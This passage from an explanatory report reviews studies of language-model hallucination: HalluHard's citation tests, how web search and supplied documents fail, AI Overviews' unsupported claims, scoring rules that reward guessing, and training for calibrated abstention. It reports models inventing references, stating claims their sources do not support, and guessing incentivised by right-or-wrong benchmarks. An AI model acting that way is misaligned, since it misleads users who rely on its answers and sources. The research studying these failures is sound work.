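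The judge evaluates code differently, because a function that looks invented may have been defined earlier in the same answer. It reads the whole response and counts it as a hallucination if it contains even one nonexistent package, import or function.

To test the judge, the researchers had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while an older automatic method that reads only search snippets matched it on 94.0% and 81.8%. So the judge is less reliable than a person on content. The check also covered only one subject.

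To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and sampled five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. They used all 200 coding questions, which gave 600 responses. The results for the two models tested with and without search were:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without |
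|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.0% | 44.8% | 35.6% | 33.5% |
| Research questions | 29.6% | 84.0% | 52.6% | 75.3% |
| Medical guidelines | 29.2% | 85.6% | 48.8% | 74.0% |
| Coding | 29.0% | 25.7% | 15.8% | 32.2% |
| Average | 30.2% | 60.0% | 38.2% | 53.8% |

Switching off web search doubled Claude's average error rate and raised GPT-5.2-thinking's by about 40%. The researchers used each API's default search settings, so these results include any cases where a model could search but didn't.

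Without web search, GPT-5.2-thinking had an average error rate of 53.8%, which was 15.6 points higher than with search. Search made more difference than reasoning or the upgrade from GPT-5-thinking. The 53.8% rate was 5 points lower than that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off (58.8%) and 11 points lower than that of GPT-5-thinking (64.8%). Temperature hardly mattered, as in the earlier experiments. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed Claude's average by 0.4 points.

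All 15 configurations without search had error rates of at least 53.8%. The open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), ranged from 75.8% to 80.1%. Fan and colleagues tested these only without search, because their APIs had no built-in search. They also left out search for Gemini, because its search tool returned links that the judge couldn't open. The comparison between search and no search therefore covers only two models, from different developers, both released in late 2025.

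On research questions without search, between 4% and 20% of a model's incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. For the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, probably because a model treats its own earlier mistakes as evidence. In coding, the rates fell as users moved from broad requests to narrow fixes.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

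For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim. Their figures also make it possible to work out how often content failed when the reference was sound:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Content failures among claims with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
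| Claude Opus 4.5, without | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, without | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references. It removed a smaller share of the unsupported claims, about two thirds for Claude and less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported claims were more common than bad references in every row. The researchers suggest this is because many other pages repeat a paper's title, so a model may memorize it, while the paper's details often appear only in its full text. Search results give the model a paper's title and address, but it still has to read the paper to describe it accurately.

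The models couldn't always read the research papers they found, because many are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search links. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Claude relied much more on encyclopedias and similar pages. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open and summarise, which probably explains some of Claude's lower error rate. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's answers were more useful to a researcher.

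### The effect of demanding citations

HalluHard's closed-book rates are far higher than OpenAI's. Without search, gpt-5-thinking got between 1.1% and 3.7% of claims wrong on LongFact and FActScore, but hallucinated 87.3% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions. Part of the difference is due to HalluHard's harder questions. Another part is very likely due to its citation requirement, because without search the model has to name sources from memory.

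The scoring rules add to the effect. In the instructions for legal questions, which resemble those for research and medicine, the judge must reject a reference if any stated detail is wrong, including the year or page, and must reject a claim that the source supports only in part. The judge extracts only claims with citations, so a true statement without one does not improve the model's score. Someone who knows from a textbook that a drug works but cites the wrong paper would fail this test, even though the claim about the drug is true.

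Other evidence confirms that models cite poorly from memory. A researcher cited in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* found that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, though it fabricated or muddled half as many as GPT-4o. The reference failure rates in HalluHard were similar, at 28.1% and 38.6%.

Bad references can't explain the whole difference between search on and off, however. When search is off, the failure rate in the last column of the table above rises from 24% to 74% for Claude and from 49% to 66% for GPT-5.2-thinking. These rates would have stayed about the same if the models had only been poor at remembering titles and dates. Some of the failures may still be true statements attached to the wrong paper, so the rates don't measure the share of claims that are false.

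A direct test would ask the same questions without requiring citations and check the claims against any reliable source. Until someone runs it, HalluHard's closed-book figures are best read as the risk of asking a model for sources it can't look up. Developers ask for such sources, often hoping to make answers more trustworthy. The judge doesn't penalise a model for admitting that it needs to check a source, so the models could have avoided many of these errors by saying so.

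### The two cases where search raised the rate

Claude's error rate on coding was 3.3 points higher with search than without it, and GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate on law was 2.1 points higher. Both differences could be chance, since a rough calculation that treats every response and claim as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 points for coding and 3.4 for law.

Two details make chance a more plausible explanation. About two thirds of Claude's increase came from Elixir, the least widely used of the four languages, where its rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0% over 150 responses. In R, its rate didn't change. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate without search was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Since the rate rose and then fell by several points across effort settings, a rise of 2.1 points is weak evidence of a real effect.

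Still, search reduced the error rate less for legal questions than for research or medical ones. Many of the legal questions came from bar exams, which test settled rules that textbooks and websites discuss at length, so the models probably remembered more of the answers. In coding, the two models differed sharply. GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate fell by more than a third in every language when it could search, perhaps because it used search to check whether packages and functions exist.

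### Obscure names and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on when models abstain. They wrote 350 short questions about art, research, history, geography and science. In art and research, they used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for invented ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented work.

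The models made up answers more often about real but obscure items than about invented ones, where they were more likely to abstain. The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it reliable. This fits the earlier example of Karpathy's papers, where a familiar name led to a guess.

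GPT-5.2-thinking abstained much more than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models abstained less with reasoning.

A quick and common way to check whether a model can do without search is to ask it about made-up people and papers. A model may pass this check by declining every time. Users are more likely to ask about real people and papers that few websites mention, and the model is more likely to guess about those.

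## When do search and supplied documents fail to help?

A model with search can still give false answers. It may answer without searching, find the wrong pages, find relevant pages that lack the answer, or write something the pages don't support. In tests on recent facts, most errors arose before the model had found the right page.

### Deciding whether to search

Searching uses computing power and adds delay, so a chatbot doesn't do it for every question. Software determines when to search based on the wording and context of each request, and companies don't disclose how. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes what can go wrong. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT denied that the capture had happened. So did Perplexity,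 a chatbot built around web search, which suggested that reports of it came from misinformation.

Wired blamed the models' knowledge cutoffs. The cutoff for its version of ChatGPT was September 2024. But when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. More news coverage was also available by then, so the two attempts aren't exactly comparable.

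The effect of these decisions on accuracy depends on how often the model searches and how well it does each way:

$$\text{overall error}=p\,e_{\text{search}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{memory}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of questions for which the model searches, $e_{\text{search}}$ is its error rate on those questions, and $e_{\text{memory}}$ is its error rate on the rest.

Skipping searches does little harm if the model can tell which questions need one. In an invented example, a model gets 5% of questions wrong when it searches and 40% wrong when it doesn't. If it searches for 90% of questions, its overall error rate is 4.5% + 4%, or 8.5%, and the few questions it didn't search for produce almost half of the errors. If it searches for only 60%, the rate rises to 19%. But if it skips the search only when it knows the answer well, so that its error rate from memory is 2%, searching for 60% of questions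 gives an overall rate of 3.8%.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested how well models make this choice. The latest version of the paper reports experiments from August 2026. Kale asked four models 783 questions about facts that predated their training cutoffs, first with search off and then with it on. Another 288 questions concerned facts that had changed since the cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models could search up to twice per question, and the prompt didn't encourage searching.

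| Model | Older facts, search off: % correct | Older facts, search on: % correct | Changed facts, search on: % correct | Changed facts: % of questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 93.9 |

On the changed facts, every answer given without a search was wrong, so $e_{\text{memory}}$ was 100%. GPT-5 skipped the search for 7.9% of these questions and got 28.6% wrong overall. Missed searches therefore caused just over a quarter of its errors, compared with about 40% for GPT-5-mini. Using the formula, GPT-5's error rate when it did search was about 22%.

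Cost doesn't seem a good reason to skip these searches. OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per thousand searches, or roughly one cent per question, not counting the extra text the model had to process. Kale also tried a simple alternative that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy on the changed facts rose to between 85% and 91%. Each model gained at least 19 points, which was more than the share of questions for which it had failed to search. Better search results must therefore account for part of the gain.

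Some of the paper's detailed tables conflict with its overall accuracy figures, so these numbers are best treated as approximate. With search on, the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence rose from 8 to 21 points. Kale's explanation, overconfidence, is incomplete. A model that is right 87% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 13 points on average, so it must also have been underconfident on some questions.

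### Finding the wrong pages

A model that decides to search still has to write a good query. One of Kale's questions asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and answered with Renata Avila, whom it found on Wikipedia. The correct answer was Pavel Richter. Kale's annotators examined wrong answers that followed a search and attributed most of them to poor queries or poor sources. Misuse of good evidence was the least common cause for every model.

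Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found a similar pattern in news. For 14 days in February 2026, they took articles from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service from that day's articles. Six models then answered all 2,100 questions with search on.

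Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 means little because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions. The multiple-choice format, with five options per question, also raised the scores. On a later day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the models had to answer in their own words.

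The researchers repeated the US and Canadian questions with search off. Accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, on a test where random guessing would score 20%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 per 25 questions. This supports the expectation that models rely heavily on search to answer questions about recent facts.

Of the 1,497 errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, 71.5% came from retrieval. In 38.8% of all the errors, the model found too little relevant material, and in 32.7% it found a source on the right topic that gave different details. It misread the correct source in only 3.3%. Three language models did the classifying, and all three agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact split is uncertain.

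Some errors occur because sources disagree, and these aren't hallucinations in the ordinary sense. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put them at 10–12%. A model that gave the higher figure was marked wrong, even though it accurately reported a real source.

Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet. Search also helped less in Hindi than in the other languages, adding only 15 points to GPT-5's score. Part of the gap arose because the Hindi service covers more local news, which the models handled poorly in every language. The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

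A search tool may also be unable to use the best page if the site restricts automated copying, as the BBC does. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. Both models were usually right, so other sites often carried the same facts.

Search can fail to help when the user's question contains a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of a set of news questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked who made up a group of six avalanche survivors, but one of the options described the nine people who had died. Four models scored 88–96% on ordinary questions but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

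Noticing a false detail didn't always lead to the right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. These scores show that search doesn't remove the weakness to false premises that Phare measured. However, another model wrote the questions to mislead, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

### Pages that lack the answer

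Suppose a search for the little-known chemist finds her employer, her publications and a prize she won, but not her birthday. The pages are relevant, but a model relying on them should still decline to give her birthday. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish relevant documents from sufficient ones, which contain enough information for someone to construct a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a page with the wrong birthday also counts as sufficient. Developers can therefore test for sufficiency without knowing the answer.

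*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between a related passage and a sufficient one with a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "404" error code its name. A passage that explains what a 404 error means is closely related but useless here, while one that names CERN is sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult questions and their documents as sufficient or insufficient, then gave them to several models from 2024:

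| Model | Sufficient documents: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient documents: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

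Claude's share of wrong answers rose from 3.2% to 36.5% when the documents were insufficient, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Each group had only 50 to 65 questions, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Adding documents can also make a model less likely to abstain. In another comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Because Gemini had answered no questions without documents, all its answers with them, both correct and wrong, were new.

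Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text makes a model more confident. Pages that repeat the chemist's name might also make the name seem familiar, which in Anthropic's account suppresses the model's tendency to decline to answer. But the prompt probably contributed too, because the version that supplied the documents required the reply to end with "The answer is:" and didn't mention the option of saying "I don't know".

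The comparison is fairer for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, because its prompts allowed "I don't know" both with and without documents. On Musique, a test whose questions require combining several facts, documents cut its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%. Correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, and wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, a test based on Wikipedia, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. So documents can reduce abstention without increasing the number of wrong answers.

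Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions whose documents were insufficient, and those may have been harder to begin with, so the documents may not explain the whole increase.

Another model can check whether the documents are sufficient, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 93% of the time. But abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three standard tests, the strongest models answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient documents, sometimes because they had learned the answer in training and sometimes because they guessed between two options.

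Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right. A simple statistical model used both to predict hallucinations, and the system abstained when the risk passed a chosen threshold. With $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong ones and $A$ abstentions, the threshold trades off two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy when answering}=\frac{C}{C+W}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{C+W}{C+W+A}$$

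A medical service might answer few questions to avoid errors, while a brainstorming tool might answer nearly all of them. For the same share of questions answered, adding the sufficiency label improved the accuracy of those answers by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone. It gave no benefit for Gemma on Musique, where the model was usually wrong. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can add it to a commercial model reached through an API.

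Fine-tuning worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. The fine-tuned model abstained on only about 2% of Musique questions and answered about 75% incorrectly, a larger share than before.

A system can also search again when the first documents aren't enough. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents may contain only the server's ID, so the system has to use that ID to look up the specifications in another database.

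### Answers that don't match their sources

A model can give a different answer from the one in its documents. Magesh and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this in *Hallucination-Free?*, which tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve documents before answering. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. HalluHard later found similar failures in newer models that cited real papers.

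Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have the same problem and reach a much larger audience. At the request of The New York Times, the startup Oumi ran 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google Search. The resulting article, which the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% by February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

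Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported the claims in the overviews. Webb (2026) reports the results for 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Of these, 39% were correct and fully supported, while 52% had the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim. The overviews averaged about three claims each, and a third of all the claims were unsupported.

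The comparison between the two versions of Gemini rests on just 158 questions:

| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all the overviews, not of the correct answers, as the Times describes them. Among correct answers, the proportion with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 158 questions may not be typical because Oumi included only those whose citations all pointed to specific passages it could find.

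An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi compared each overview with the passages it linked to, but Google's system may have used other parts of those pages or sources it didn't show. Oumi also used its own AI model to judge whether claims were supported, and checked that model by hand on only a small sample. The company sells tools for building such models, so it benefits from publicity about the problem.

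Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The wrong answers, about 3% of the test, might explain up to a third of the 9% error rate. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version that Google built. But that version uses a subset of the same difficult questions, so the reply doesn't address whether they resemble real searches.

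Google also found that Gemini 3 alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time and said AI Overviews were more accurate. The 28% and Oumi's 9% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of search. The same is true of the two figures often compared for GPT-5.

Some of the errors occurred even though Google had found the right page. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which listed him among its inductees, but wrote in its overview that there was no record of his induction.

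### Why a real citation can mislead

A real page takes longer to check than an invented reference, which a reader can often expose by searching for it and finding nothing. Google's overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The overview cited a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who saw "1987" first on the Wikipedia page might have stopped there and accepted the answer.

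How often a model cites sources isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy. In the BBC test, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy across all six models, though six models are too few to rule one out.

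They also argue that people rely more on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30% of the time. Their test didn't measure readers' beliefs, so it can't show how much a link adds to that reliance. They cite survey evidence that about a third of Americans who get news from chatbots find it hard to tell what is true. For those readers, a link to a recognisable website may be one of the few clues they have, but such links appear beside both true and false answers.

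Opening the link doesn't always reveal an error, because the page itself may be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first in a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. Anyone who followed the link would have found that Google had reported the page accurately, and would have needed a second source to discover that the championship was invented.

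## Can a model be trained to admit what it does not know without outside help?

Developers can train a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, and the best models of late 2026 do this far better than those of 2025. But a model that declines more often usually withholds some correct answers too. Most tests penalize those missing answers but give no credit for avoiding false ones, so developers have a reason to let their models keep guessing.

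### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Suppose a test asks a model for the little-known chemist's birthday and awards one point for the right date and nothing for any other reply. "I don't know" always scores zero, while a random date earns a point about once in 365 tries. More generally, a model with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q$ if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should answer however small $q$ is. OpenAI proves this for any test that scores answers as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it also covers a model with search whenever the search fails to find the answer.

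Most of the tests that developers compete on work this way. OpenAI examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades each response from 1 to 10, but under its instructions a passable answer containing false claims may still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

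Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the same argument, that developers use these scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and training methods. Adding one more hallucination test would change little, because abstaining lowers a model's score on nearly every other test. By contrast, a developer can use a single test to stop a model from opening its replies with "Certainly", because dropping that word doesn't lower its other scores.

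In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% versus 22%), but it answered 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### A price for wrong answers

The remedy is to take points away for mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and an abstention scores 0, then the expected score for answering is

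$$q-(1-q)L$$

This is above zero only when $q>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence $t$, the tester sets $L/(1+L)=t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The 2025 version of the paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, which contradicts its own formula and would put the threshold at 67%. The 2026 version has 3.)

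Applied to the SimpleQA results, with scores per 100 questions, the penalty changes the ranking:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But at a penalty of 1 it also scores below zero, because only 46% of the answers it gave were right. At that penalty, a program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero and beat both models.

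Neither model was told about a penalty, so the table can't show how they would behave if they were. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the scoring in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right threshold depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. When a test doesn't state the threshold, a model that guesses more will score higher under some rules and a model that declines more will score higher under others, but neither result shows whether the model can adjust to a stated threshold.

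### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models, again with SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers without outside information. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first. Otherwise, it abstains.

They began with the ordinary questions and no mention of scoring. They report accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1, and subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers, to within about a point:

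| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Per 100 questions, GPT-5 lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers and avoided 19 wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it removed between a third and two thirds of their false answers. The check can't catch every false answer, because a model that has learned a common myth will probably repeat it both times.

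The researchers then added the scoring rules to the questions. Under rules that required a best guess every time, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. It had previously declined about a third of the questions, so by declining it had withheld roughly 9 right answers per 100 questions and avoided roughly 24 wrong ones. gpt-5-thinking-mini had also been withholding right answers, and with the rules stated it became more accurate than o4-mini.

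Other versions of the rules gave partial credit for abstaining, which affects a model's best strategy in the same way as a penalty for errors. Half credit is equivalent to a penalty of 1. With half credit and no two-answer check, Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 points out of 100, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 18. A developer using an API could get some of this benefit by adding a sentence to the prompt.

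The instruction worked less well when wrong answers carried larger penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering many questions they weren't sure enough about. A model can follow a rule such as "answer only if you are 75% sure" only as well as it can estimate its chance of being right, and assistant training often makes that estimate less accurate.

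The experiment used finished models. It shows that open rubrics reward a technique for reducing false answers, but it doesn't show that developers who adopted them would produce models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions a penalty, and keep guessing in ordinary use.

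### Rewarding doubt during training

The same scoring can serve as the reward in training. Suppose a model writes ten responses to a training question, of which two are right, six are wrong and two are abstentions. A common method makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If only right answers earn a point, the average is 0.2, and wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so training makes them less likely by the same amount. If wrong answers also lose a point, the average falls to −0.4, so an abstention scores above average and training makes it more likely.

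A fixed penalty for wrong answers is a stronger incentive to abstain than examples alone. Mistral still rarely abstained after Joren and colleagues trained it to imitate "I don't know" answers. But a fixed penalty also builds a single threshold into the weights, so a hospital and a quiz writer who download the same model get the same degree of caution.

Training a model to state its confidence avoids this problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues did so in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which OpenAI's paper cites among work on expressing degrees of uncertainty. The model gives an answer and a number $c$ between 0 and 1 for its confidence. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

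$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from what happened. If the answer has a true probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$q-q(1-c)^2-(1-q)c^2$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the true probability $q$ of being right. A model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.09 if it reports 30% confidence, and −0.27 if it reports 90%. When $c = q$, the expected reward is $q^2$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this training substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

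The method teaches a model to attach a warning to a doubtful answer, and lets whoever uses the model decide when it should abstain. A developer can show only answers above 75% confidence, and a user with less at stake can accept 40%. But unless someone builds that step, the model would still give a date for the chemist's birthday, with a very low confidence score beside it. OpenAI notes that exact probabilities can also sound strange in conversation, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

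In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate "confession" stating whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault carries no penalty. The model often confessed to problems that its answer had left out, although training improved this only modestly. A confession can expose a guess if something in the model marks the answer as a guess, but it is unlikely to expose an error that the model would give with high confidence every time. Confessions also help only people who ask for them.

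### Does reasoning training make models less willing to abstain?

The scoring problem is clearest in training that rewards correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, because the reward usually includes nothing for abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training makes models worse at recognising when to abstain. It used more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that no one could properly answer as asked. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, a dog owner gives the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Asking for the weight or expressing uncertainty counts as abstaining, as does saying "I don't know".

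Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they came from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B came from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average after the reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. Many of those questions were ordinary test problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary information, and the reasoning models often invented it. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

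The models' written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. This resembles the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2, which existed in the base model but led to refusals only after assistant training. If models can already detect missing information, developers may only need to train them to act on it.

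The two comparisons don't prove that rewards are the cause, because the DeepSeek model learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose makers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example answers and human preferences, then declined in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify. Abstention on questions with missing context, however, dropped sharply in the first stage. The researchers suspect that the example answers included few such questions.

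In other results, reasoning did not consistently make models overconfident. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 and found no consistent trend in abstention. o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are both reasoning models, but only gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often on SimpleQA. In HalluHard's test of obscure and invented names, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more and the DeepSeek models less. A plausible explanation is that reasoning training reduces abstention when the reward doesn't account for it, and that some developers now reward abstention, but these comparisons can't confirm that.

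The benchmark is also limited because the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the small Llama model that classified responses as abstentions or not was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample. A system prompt describing when a model shouldn't give a definite answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many needless refusals, a finding that people who write their own system prompts can use immediately.

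### Where models stand without search

AbstentionBench consists mostly of questions that nobody could answer. The chemist's birthday is different, because the answer exists but the model has not learned it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test for this situation. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models get no documents or tools, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A raw model used without such an instruction may therefore do worse.

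With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, the test reports

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

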